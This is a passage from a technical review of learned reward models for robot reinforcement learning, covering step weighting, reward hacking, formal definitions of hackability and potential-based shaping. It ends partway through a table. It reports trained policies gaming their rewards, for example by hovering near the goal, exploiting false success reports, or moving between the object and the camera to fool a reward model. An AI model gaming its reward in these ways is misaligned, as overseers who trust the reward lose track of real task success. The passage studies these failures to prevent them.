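wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(−d/τ) over all steps in the clip).

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 0.7, a step at distance 0.1 has 2.7 times the weight of one at distance 0.8. The preference model compares weighted sums of rewards, so the steps with the largest weights influence what it learns the most. The reward for a heavily weighted step can be positive or negative because SPW, unlike Hindsight PRIOR, doesn't set a target for any step.

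Gao and colleagues trained policies offline on eight Meta-World tasks, with 200 preferences per task. SPW succeeded in an average of 69% of attempts, compared with 42% for the plain preference model. The gain was largest on sweeping, where success rose from 23.2% to 74.8%. On putting the lid on a box, it rose from 2.0% to 41.2%.

Performance was clearly worse when τ was raised to infinity, which makes all the weights equal. This ablation keeps the preferences, the network and the policy-learning algorithm the same, but it removes the information in the demonstration as well as the emphasis, because the demonstration has no effect when the weights are equal.

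The weighting itself seems to matter, because two other ways of using the same demonstration were not much better than leaving it out. Training the policy to imitate the demonstration before learning from preferences gave an average of 41%, and generating extra preferences from it gave 45%. How the weights enter the training also matters. When Gao and colleagues put SPW's weights into Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss, success fell from 74.8% to 36.8% on sweeping and from 59.0% to 32.8% on pulling a handle. They suggest that the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss.

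SPW's weights measure how similar a step is to an expert's behaviour, not how much it affects whether the episode succeeds. Steps where the robot crosses empty air exactly as the expert did get large weights, while a step where it fumbles the grasp in a way the expert never did gets a small one, even though that fumble may have determined the outcome.

### Forwards, backwards or neither

*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler labelling task, in which annotators mark a short interval of video as +1 if the robot made progress, −1 if it went backwards and 0 if little changed. Annotators could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift this way, compared with 100 when they marked the boundaries between subtasks. A network learns to predict the labels and whether the task is complete, and a program adds up the predictions to produce a progress curve.

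ARM, short for advantage reward modelling, uses this progress curve to weight the actions a robot imitates, not to reward the robot during practice. It measures the gain in progress over each group of actions and adjusts it for the length of the episode. Actions with an average gain get a weight of 0.5, while those with a gain two standard deviations above average get 1 and those with a gain two standard deviations below get 0.

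Mao and colleagues tested ARM on a real two-armed robot that had to take a towel from a pile, fold it and put it in a box. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.5 on 972 recordings, including 163 of corrections:

| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation with equal weights | 62.1% |
| Weights from SARM, a progress model that uses subtask boundaries | 78.5% |
| ARM's progress curve with SARM's weighting formula | 92.3% |
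| ARM's progress curve and weighting formula | 99.4% |

Without the emphasis (first row), the robot did much worse. But ARM's labels give only the direction of a change, so a grasp that raises the chance of success by 0.45 and a movement that raises it by 0.01 both count as +1. The large improvement therefore suggests that it helps to recognise setbacks and idle time, which t/T labels mark as progress. It is weaker evidence that singling out the few decisive moments helps. The rise from 78.5% to 92.3% may also come partly from ARM's network, whose design differs from SARM's.

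### States that only look decisive

A model can emphasise a state for reasons unrelated to the state's effect on success. Hindsight PRIOR's world model has no information about the task, so it would give a clip the same attention weights whether the goal was to open a drawer or to close it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Verma and Metcalf found high attention at the point where the character jumps off a platform, which matters for many goals. A cup that the arm knocks over on its way to the drawer may also help to predict what follows, even though it is irrelevant to the task.

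*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), which presented the first version of the method, defined important states as those the policy visits often. This was further from the idea of a critical state, since for a robot arm it would include a lot of free motion. The paper also warned about clips that win a comparison only because the other clip was worse. If a clip of the gripper hovering beats one of it dropping the bowl, a model that looks for the reason within the winning clip may reward hovering. To address this, the paper used a second model that processes both clips together.

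Estimates of the advantage can be wrong as well. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) identifies critical states as those where a policy strongly prefers a few actions, or where its estimated values differ most between actions. In one of its examples, the policy strongly prefers the wrong action. A reward built from such estimates would emphasise a state that matters but teach the robot the wrong action there.

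Researchers could use a simulator to check directly whether a learned reward emphasises the states that matter most. They could reset the robot to a state, try several actions 100 times each, let the policy finish each episode, and compare the actions' success rates. Each rate would have a standard error of at most five percentage points, small enough to detect the 38-point advantage of the better grasp angle. Testing ten actions in each of 20 states would take 20,000 episodes, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical arm.

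*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) compared estimates of each action's advantage with the true values, which can be calculated exactly in the simple world it used. In that world, a single row of cells, an agent has to fetch a key from one end and open a door at the other. A language model that reviewed about 10 past attempts estimated the advantages as accurately as simple averaging did from about 1,000. The method needs a short list of possible actions, so it doesn't transfer directly to a robot arm.

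The manipulation studies used less direct checks. Mao and colleagues compared ARM's output with labelled progress. Gao and colleagues compared SPW's rewards with Meta-World's hand-written ones and found that they matched much more closely than the plain preference model's rewards did. But a hand-written reward can stay high the whole time the robot is carrying an object, even though those states matter little, so a close match doesn't show that SPW identifies the critical states.

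## How do learned rewards create incentives nobody intended?

A reward that emphasises the wrong states may only slow a robot down. A worse outcome is reward hacking, in which the robot earns a high reward without doing the task. Three faults can cause it:

- The reward has the wrong optimum. Even if its model estimates progress perfectly, something other than finishing the task earns the most.
- The model makes errors in states unlike its training data, and the robot finds states that the model overrates.
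- A success detector gives false positives, meaning that it reports success when the task isn't complete.

A sparse reward computed from a simulator's exact state has none of these faults, apart from the small effect of discounting, as long as the success condition describes what people want. On a physical robot, the success check may be a trained model or a rule applied to camera images. Either can produce false positives, and a trained model can also go wrong in unfamiliar states.

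### Why hovering can pay more than finishing

Suppose a robot receives its estimated progress as a reward at every step, and success ends the episode. It is holding the bowl just above the plate, at a progress of 0.9. If it puts the bowl down, it earns 1 and the episode is over. If it hovers there forever, its return is

0.9 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.9 / (1 − γ),

which is 90 for γ = 0.99. A limit of 200 further steps lowers this only to about 78. Without a limit, hovering is the better choice for any γ above 0.1. The estimate of 0.9 may be exactly right, so a more accurate model wouldn't help.

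The problem comes from combining a positive reward at every step with an episode that ends at success. If the episode continued after success and the robot kept earning 1 per step, finishing would be worth 100 and would be the better choice. A completion bonus of more than 89 would have the same effect. Robometer subtracts 1 per step, which makes hovering worth −10 and finishing at once worth 0. A reward for the change in progress gives hovering zero reward.

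Hand-written rewards had this kind of fault long before learned ones became common. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell recount that the program received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles near the start. With a reward of 1 per metre of progress, each lap of a circle 10 metres across would earn about 10. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a boat in a racing game that also circled, collecting power-ups instead of following the track. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of feedback on the boat's behaviour might have prevented this.

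In experiments by Popov and colleagues, an arm learning to stack Lego bricks held on to its brick instead of letting go. Their full set of rewards gives almost 0.5 per step for holding the brick close to its place on the other one, and 1 per step for a finished stack until the episode ends. Stacking is therefore the best policy for an arm that can do it reliably. But suppose 100 steps remain, and letting go means 10 steps without any reward. Holding on yields about 50. Letting go yields 90 if the brick ends up stacked and nothing if it falls, so it is the better choice only if the arm succeeds more than about 56% of the time. An arm that is still learning may never become that reliable. In another of their failed designs, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. Flipping the brick presumably raised that point enough to count as a grasp.

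### Errors in unfamiliar states

A model can score recorded attempts accurately and still give misleading rewards in training, because training favors whatever behavior scores highly. Suppose the model's errors on unfamiliar failures are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Among 1,000 equally bad failures, the average score is about correct, but the highest is about 0.32 too high on average, and training makes failures like that one more common. With more practice, the robot tries more states and finds larger errors.

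General-purpose VLMs are especially prone to this because robot scenes differ from most of the images they learned from. A common VLM reward converts the camera image and the written instruction into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports three problems with such rewards on Meta-World. The image embeddings grouped by camera angle rather than by task. The reward fluctuated during a perfect button press and often fell as the arm approached the button. Images from one task were often about as similar to another task's instruction as to their own.

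Irrelevant actions also tend to get small positive scores. A false score of 0.05 at each of 500 steps adds up to 25, far more than a reward of 1 for success. MARVL reduces these scores with a threshold θ, taken from the scores in the first 10,000 steps of training. A score r becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−κ(r − θ))),

where κ sets how sharp the threshold is. With κ = 50, a score 0.1 below the threshold shrinks to 0.007, and one 0.1 above it becomes 0.993.

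MARVL also fine-tunes the VLM to separate the scene from the camera angle, and divides each task into stages. On eight Meta-World tasks, it led to higher success rates and faster learning than earlier VLM rewards. When Zhou and colleagues removed only the threshold, the robot learned to open a door more slowly, and its success rate at pressing a button collapsed during training. The small false scores therefore harmed learning even with the other improvements in place.

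### Rewarding only confident progress

In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withhold the reward when the model's estimate of the robot's progress is too uncertain. They divide a single successful demonstration into overlapping five-frame clips and use each clip's position in the video as its measure of progress. A network compares the robot's most recent clip with every clip in the demonstration and picks the best match. The robot earns 1 if the match is strong enough and the matched clip is further along than any point the robot has already reached. Otherwise it earns 0, so it gains nothing by hovering or repeating a stage.

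Without the condition on the strength of the match, a failure could earn a lot. If the robot drops a shirt on the floor, one of the demonstration's clips must still be the closest match, and it could be a late one. RARM sets the threshold for clip j by comparing the demonstration with itself:

δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5,

where mⱼ is the highest score that clip j gets against any clip in the demonstration. If mⱼ is 3.0, RARM ignores matches below 2.5. The network that produces the scores learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles. It learned to give high scores to two clips from the same part of a video, and low scores if one of them came from elsewhere or ran backwards.

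Yang and colleagues compared how much reward a successful and a failed attempt at folding a shirt would earn. For each model, they gave a reward of 1 whenever its estimate of progress reached a new maximum. The failure earned 97% as much as the success with GVL, 88% with Robometer, and 50% with RARM. When they removed RARM's threshold, the failure earned almost 1.9 times as much as the success. The threshold was clearly essential here, but this is only one pair of attempts, and the other models do not normally give rewards in this way.

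The researchers then used DSRL to improve π₀ on a physical robot with two arms. The table shows successes in 30 test attempts, before training and after 90 practice episodes with each reward:

| Task | Before training | Sparse reward | Robometer | RARM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing a container between the arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
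| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

In the container-passing task, Robometer did worse than the sparse reward after 30, 60 and 90 practice episodes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable progress estimates. Feedback at every step can therefore slow learning, even when it comes from one of the better reward models. RARM did best on all four tasks, with its largest advantage on folding. The robot almost never completed all three stages of the fold by chance, so the sparse reward gave it little to learn from.

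In simulation, RARM performed best overall among the learned rewards on four Meta-World and five LIBERO tasks. Every robot in that comparison also received a reward for success, but none trained on the success reward alone, so only the experiments on the physical robot show an advantage over the sparse reward. On the two simulated tasks used to test variants of the method, removing the threshold or making it too strict led to worse policies. With a very strict threshold, almost nothing counts as a match, so the reward becomes nearly sparse again.

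RARM can still estimate progress wrongly with high confidence. An unstable grasp may look the same as a firm one on camera, and in a task with repeated movements, the same image may match several levels of progress. RARM also doesn't penalize lost progress, so a robot that folds the shirt and then unfolds it keeps the reward for folding it.

### Judging movements instead of appearances

A task can look nearly finished in an image even though the robot has just made a mistake. If the bowl is next to the plate, the arm may be about to put it on the plate or may have just knocked it off. A reward that depends only on how close to finished the task looks in the image gives both cases the same score.

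Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, judge each movement instead. They trained a model on videos of people and robots performing tasks, without labelled failures. Given four recent frames and the instruction, it predicts how the scene would change over the next half second if all went well. The prediction is an arrow in the space of image embeddings. The reward depends on how well the actual change, a second arrow, agrees with it. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows and m measures how similar their lengths are, the reward is

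r = c · m − 0.3 · (1 − m),

limited to between −1 and 1. The value of m is 1 for equal lengths, and 0.5 if one arrow is twice as long as the other.

The reward is 1 for a movement of the right size in the right direction and −1 for the same movement in the opposite direction. If the scene changes in nearly the right direction (c = 0.9) but only half as much as it should, the reward is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. If nothing moves, the reward is about −0.3, so the robot is penalized for hovering.

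This penalty can disappear in training, however. Zhang and colleagues put different rewards on the same scale by subtracting an average reward, which they compute beforehand from existing recordings or early attempts. If that average were −0.4, standing still would earn a positive reward, and hovering could again earn more than finishing. Judging movements addresses the model's errors, but it doesn't guarantee that finishing the task earns the most reward.

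Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on the two LIBERO tasks that Liang and colleagues had used for Robometer, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded at both tasks almost every time. Those trained with Robo-Dopamine, a VLM trained to estimate progress, learned neither task, though they often earned high rewards. Dream2Reward therefore avoided a failure of another learned reward. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the sparse reward, which had also led to almost full success in Robometer's experiments, so their result does not show that Dream2Reward is better than the sparse reward.

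The researchers also scored 400 recordings from a physical robot. A randomly chosen success had a higher average reward than a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time for Dream2Reward, 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while every failure came from a policy. A model that only distinguished human demonstrations from policy attempts, and otherwise ranked recordings at random, would also score 93%. A separate set of robot recordings, covering 40 tasks and rated for quality, gives better evidence. On the poor attempts, Dream2Reward gave below-neutral rewards on 75% of steps, compared with 41% for Robometer and 6% for Robo-Dopamine.

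Zhang and colleagues then used the rewards for offline learning on four real tasks, with 50 test attempts each. The overall success rate was 17% for imitation alone, 28% with Robometer and 34.5% with Dream2Reward. Dream2Reward's 6.5-point lead over Robometer is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but its improvement over imitation is much too large to be due to chance.

### When a detector reports false successes

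A success detector can cause reward hacking even if the robot gets just one reward per episode. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a VLM to judge whether a video of the robot showed the completed task, and this judgment was the only reward. In Meta-World's assembly task, where the robot has to put a nut on a peg, the reward rose during training while the true success rate stayed at zero in all five runs. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

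They measured the errors on Robomimic's task of moving a can. The VLM recognised all of the clips that showed a completed task, but it also reported success in 26.1% of the clips that didn't. At first sight, this shouldn't stop the robot from learning. If the robot truly succeeds with probability p and the error rates stay the same, its average reward is

p + 0.261 · (1 − p) = 0.261 + 0.739p,

which is still highest when the robot always succeeds. But the error rates don't stay the same, because the robot can choose how to fail. If the VLM accepts nearly every video that ends with the can in the air, a robot that picks it up and holds it there earns close to 1 every time. It then has almost no reason to learn the rest of the task.

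Their remedy, Demo2Reward, improves the instruction given to the VLM, using as few as three demonstrations. A second VLM looks at the detector's mistakes and suggests a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it scores better on

(share of incomplete clips judged correctly) + 0.01 · (share of completed clips judged correctly).

Because the weight is small, a false success lowers the score much more than a missed one. For the can, the new instruction raised the score from 0.749 to 1.007. It produced no false successes on these clips, but it recognised only 68.8% of the true successes. An instruction that always led to the answer "no" would have scored almost as high, at 1.000. To avoid selecting such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search ten times and keep the best result.

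The new instructions described the objects and listed visible conditions for success. One called a blue stick red, which matched how the VLM interpreted the images better than the correct colour did. An instruction like this could easily stop working if the camera or lighting changed.

Training with the improved instructions raised robots' success rates by up to 40% across two Robomimic tasks and four Meta-World tasks. In pushing a coffee mug, a robot trained this way performed similarly to one trained on the true reward. A physical robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a manually defined success check. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

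The higher success rates of the trained robots are better evidence for the method than the zero false positives, which Gumbsch and colleagues measured on the same clips they used to choose the instruction. The incomplete clips were all successful demonstrations cut short, so they included none of the dropped cans or other real failures that the detector encounters during training.

People, like detectors, can misjudge whether a robot has succeeded, and a reward model trained on their judgments can learn the same mistake. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera in a way that tricked its reward model.

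### Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of when a reward can lead to hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the learned one. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the learned reward prefers a policy that is actually worse.

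In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never gets a higher reward for a result that is worth less. Some omissions are therefore harmless, but only if the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

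Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can also choose at random between actions, with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Otherwise, a policy can trade a little of one thing for more of another. Suppose a learned reward equals the success rate plus 0.1 times the share of time spent near the bowl. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time and spends 40% of its time near the bowl scores 0.54. One that succeeds 49% of the time and spends 60% of its time there scores 0.55, so training can make the robot slightly worse at the task.

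As this example shows, a hackable reward need not do much damage. The definition covers any reversal, however small, even if training would never reach the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that it may be best to treat learned rewards as aids to learning rather than as definitions of the goal.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its results, relative to a base policy under which the learned and true rewards are correlated. Hacking occurs if optimising the learned reward lowers the true reward below the base policy's. If the base policy succeeds 20% of the time, a drop to 10% would count as hacking, but a rise to 25% would not, even if the learned reward had risen far more. This definition suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch, because a policy that never succeeds can't do any worse. A case like the nut assembly would not count if the base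 policy also had a success rate of zero.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to errors in a world model's predictions. A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that, on the same large sets of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof compares the small changes to each policy that would raise its value in the model with those that would raise it in reality. Unless these always agree, some change improves the policy in the model but makes it worse in reality. The result of Skalse and colleagues is a special case, since their argument also concerns two ways of valuing the same policies.

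The paper also shows when the reversals must be small. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, measured as total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and reality can't both disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε if

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, this rules out reversals larger than about 0.1, out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it rules out only reversals larger than about 10, out of 100. Small errors therefore matter much more when the robot gives more weight to future rewards. Like the theory of Skalse and colleagues, these results assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't apply directly to a robot arm.

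### How hacking shows in training curves

Learned reward and true success often rise together at first, then success collapses while the reward keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments that show this pattern with both learned and hand-written rewards, and note that the collapse can be sudden. In the nut-assembly experiment, success never rose at all. In both cases, a plot of the learned reward alone would have looked like steady improvement.

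The clearest sign of reward hacking is a learned reward that keeps rising while the robot gets no better at any part of the task. A fall in success isn't enough to diagnose hacking. In the Meta-World experiments of Gumbsch and colleagues, success also declined slightly after its peak when the robot trained on the true reward, probably because the learning algorithm was unstable. A high learned reward with no successes can also occur without hacking, because an accurate progress model gives a positive score to a robot that gets halfway.

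Zhang and colleagues used two measures to compare rewards. The first is the average learned reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1, minus the true success rate, over the last quarter of the policies saved during training. On closing the microwave, this gap was 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine and almost exactly zero for Dream2Reward. The second is the true success rate of the 20% of saved policies with the highest learned reward, which was 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine. Anyone who had used Robo-Dopamine's score to choose a policy would almost certainly have picked one that couldn't close the microwave.

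## Can a learned reward be added without changing the goal?

Hovering next to the goal pays when a robot keeps the reward for its progress however the episode ends. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive by taking the reward back. With a learned score as the potential Φ, each step from a state s to the next state s′ earns the sparse reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policies stay the same for any Φ, even if a model's estimates of progress are badly wrong. But this guarantee has conditions that robot experiments don't always meet, and it doesn't cover how quickly the robot learns.

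### Why the extra reward cancels out

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice. The robot gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves. All these pairs cancel, and the sum shrinks to

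γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless episode with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, because γᴺ shrinks to zero. Either way, the total added reward doesn't depend on what the robot did.

Now start the sum at any state s, let the robot take action a, and average over everything that could happen next. If Q(s, a) is the expected return from the sparse reward, the expected return with shaping is

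Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping subtracts the state's potential from the value of every action in that state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. If a careful grasp has a value of 0.8, a careless one 0.5, and the state a potential of 0.6, the shaped values are 0.2 and −0.1, and the careful grasp is still 0.3 higher.

This holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that falls 0.02 short of the optimum under the shaped reward also falls 0.02 short under the sparse reward. Going in circles, as the bicycle did, doesn't increase the total reward either. With γ = 0.99, moving from progress 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.095 and moving back subtracts 0.104.

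*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any reward change other than rescaling or potential-based shaping can make a worse policy optimal in some task, unless more is assumed about the task. The theorem for success visitation matching relies on such an assumption, that actions have deterministic effects.

The paper's experiments used potentials based on rough estimates of the remaining time. In a grid where each move went in the intended direction at least 80% of the time, the potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, so a cell eight moves from the goal had a potential of −10. In another grid, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. These potentials substantially reduced learning time.

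### The end of an episode

Robot episodes end, so the final term γᴺΦ(s_N) matters. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the wrong final state has the higher shaped reward for any γ above about 0.1.

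The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the end could have the same misleading potentials. With a final potential of zero, the shaping reward on the last step cancels all the credit the robot has built up. A robot at progress 0.9 that finishes the task receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on that step, and one that runs out of time at the same progress receives −0.9.

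Grześ points out that reaching a time limit also ends an episode. The robot may then be in a state that it passes through in the middle of other episodes. The state's potential must be zero only when an episode ends there, and otherwise it can keep its usual value.

### Waiting or attempting

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot is holding a bowl just above the plate, at progress 0.9. It can try to put the bowl down, which takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.85. If it fails, the bowl falls on the floor and the episode ends at progress 0. The robot can also wait, which keeps the progress at 0.9 but never completes the task.

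Suppose the only reward is the plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A success earns 0.1 and a failure −0.9, so the attempt is worth

0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.9 = −0.05.

Waiting is worth 0, so the robot does better by never trying, even though it would succeed 85% of the time.

With the sparse reward plus F and a final potential of zero, the attempt is again worth 0.85 − 0.9 = −0.05. But waiting now yields 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, which adds up to −0.009 / 0.01 = −0.9 over an endless wait. A time limit doesn't change this total, because the last step subtracts the remaining credit.

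| Reward | Attempting | Waiting | Advantage of attempting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse reward | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Plain progress differences | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Sparse reward plus plain differences | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Sparse reward plus F | −0.05 | −0.90 | 0.85 |

Potential-based shaping gives the same advantage as the sparse reward alone, but adding the sparse reward to the plain differences also solves the problem in this case. A success reward of 0.06 would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

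Whether the robot gets stuck therefore depends on the weights and on how good it is at the task. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth 2p − 0.9 under the sparse reward plus plain differences, so attempting beats waiting only if p is above 0.45. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time would do better by waiting, unless the reward for success were more than 2. With F, attempting beats waiting by p, however small p is. The difference matters early in training, when most attempts fail.

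*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "semantic trap". It shows that a plain difference in progress equals F plus an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for being in a state with high progress. At progress 0.9, the extra reward is 0.009 per step, which exactly cancels the penalty for waiting under F. Waiting becomes the best choice only if an attempt also risks losing progress, because an attempt that never failed would finish the task and earn 0.1, while waiting would earn nothing.

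### Shaping as a first guess

A potential can help learning without changing what is optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping acts as a first guess at the value of each state.

In Q-learning, a program keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and corrects an entry after each step. Compare two learners. One has a table that starts at zero, and it receives F as an extra reward. The other receives no shaping, but each entry in its table starts at Φ(s). After a step with reward r, the first learner's initial correction is proportional to

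r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The second learner's correction is proportional to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus its current estimate. At the start, this sum is also r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). As long as the learners have the same experiences, their tables keep changing by equal amounts, so they always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most learning programs choose actions by comparing values within a state, so both learners behave the same way.

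How quickly an agent learns depends on how good its initial value estimates are. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. If they are too high and actions have predictable effects, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent finds that an action is worse than expected and moves on to ones it hasn't tried.

The equivalence is exact when the values are stored in a table. A robot arm has continuous positions, and its learning algorithm usually estimates values with a neural network, which can't easily be set to start at a chosen value in every state. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still have an advantage here, because the potential can be any function of the state.

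### Potentials that change during training

Many learned rewards change while the robot practises. Suppose a state's potential is 0.5 when the robot arrives, and retraining raises it to 0.7 before the robot leaves. If the next shaping reward subtracts 0.7, it no longer cancels the 0.5 added on arrival, and the robot in effect receives a penalty of 0.2, before discounting, for visiting that state.

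Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if each potential keeps the value it had when the robot arrived:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. In the example, the robot gains 0.5 on arrival and loses 0.5 on leaving, before discounting. The potential never has to settle down. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate this with potentials that vary randomly throughout training.

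Adding a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing the robot's starting value estimates. This equivalence no longer holds if the potential changes during training, because the starting values can't reflect later changes. A changing potential can therefore keep influencing where the robot explores.

Müller and Kudenko recalculate the shaping rewards for all the robot's stored experience each time they retrain their model. Every stored step then uses the same version of the potential, so the terms cancel as they would with a fixed potential.

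### Robo-Dopamine: evidence from robots

Tan and colleagues combine potential-based shaping with a large progress model trained on 35 million samples from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model compares images from before and after a movement, often from several cameras, and estimates the relative change in progress. If progress was 0.6, a score of +0.5 means the robot has covered half the remaining distance and is now at 0.8, while a score of −0.5 means it has lost half its progress and is now at 0.3. Progress therefore always stays between 0 and 1.

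The model estimates current progress in three ways and averages the results. It adds up the changes so far, compares the current images with the start, and compares them with the goal. An optional check reduces the model's influence when the estimates from the two comparisons differ, as they often do in unfamiliar situations. With the setting used in simulation, estimates of 0.4 and 0.6 would reduce the weight of an update to about 4% of its normal value. For a new task, the model needs one human demonstration.

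The table compares training on this reward with training on the sparse reward. It gives the number of episodes each method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate.

| Tasks | Reward | Final success rate | Episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 simulated | Sparse | 79.9% | 560 |
| 10 simulated | Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 |
| 8 real | Sparse | 68.0% | 183 |
| 8 real | Robo-Dopamine | 95.2% | 150 |

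The simulated results are consistent with the theory. The final success rates are nearly equal, but the robot needs 29% fewer episodes to reach that level with the learned reward.

On the real tasks, which included folding a towel and fitting a cap on a pen, the final success rate was 27 points higher with Robo-Dopamine than with the sparse reward. The learned reward's advantage in speed was also bigger than the episode counts suggest, because reaching 80% of the final rate meant reaching 76% success with Robo-Dopamine and only 54% with the sparse reward. But the learning algorithms seem to have differed. According to the main text, Robo-Dopamine was used with Cal-QL, and the sparse reward with ConRFT, which adds imitation learning to Cal-QL. The appendix lists ConRFT as the algorithm for the real experiments. If the main text is right, some of the 27 points could come from the algorithm.

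In an ablation on three real tasks, removing "policy-invariant shaping" lowered the average success rate from 85.0% to 41.3%, which looks like strong evidence for the potential-based form. Tan and colleagues report that without it the robot reached states that were good enough and stayed there, as expected from the semantic trap.

However, neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the reward used in that ablation. The naive alternative in the paper is the plain difference in progress, with no separate reward for success. If the robot received this reward, the ablation removed both the success reward and the discount in the shaping term. In the bowl example, restoring the success reward was enough to make an 85% attempt worthwhile. The ablation shows that some other reward worked much worse, but not that the reward has to be potential-based.

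Tan and colleagues prove invariance for endless episodes, but the episodes in their experiments end, and they do not mention setting the potential to zero when that happens. Suppose the robot is at progress 0.9 with one step left, and the potential keeps its usual value when the episode ends. Waiting then reduces the reward by only 0.009. An attempt adds 1.09 if it succeeds and subtracts 0.9 if it fails, so it is better than waiting only if it succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is harmless for a policy that nearly always succeeds, but it could bring back the trap for one that still fails often.

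### VLM-PBRS: the same scores as a potential or a reward

Müller and Kudenko tested more directly what happens when the learned scores are poor. Their method, VLM-PBRS, converts a VLM's image comparisons into a potential between 0 and 0.9 and sets that potential to zero at the end of an episode. The 0.9 limit keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the step that reaches the goal always earns a positive reward.

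The researchers compared VLM-PBRS with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that trains the same kind of model but uses its scores directly as a reward. Both methods also received the sparse reward and used small VLMs with 8 or 16 billion parameters. The researchers trained policies from scratch on four Meta-World tasks and three Franka Kitchen tasks, with five runs of each method.

To measure the quality of the VLM's answers, they took 100 images per task from expert attempts and asked the VLM to compare every pair in both orders. Always choosing the second image would give an accuracy of 49.5%. On five tasks, the results were:

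| Task | VLM accuracy | Scores used directly (RL-VLM-F) | Scores used as a potential (VLM-PBRS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a microwave | 75.3% | helped | helped |
| Turning on a stove burner | 70.2% | interfered with learning | helped |
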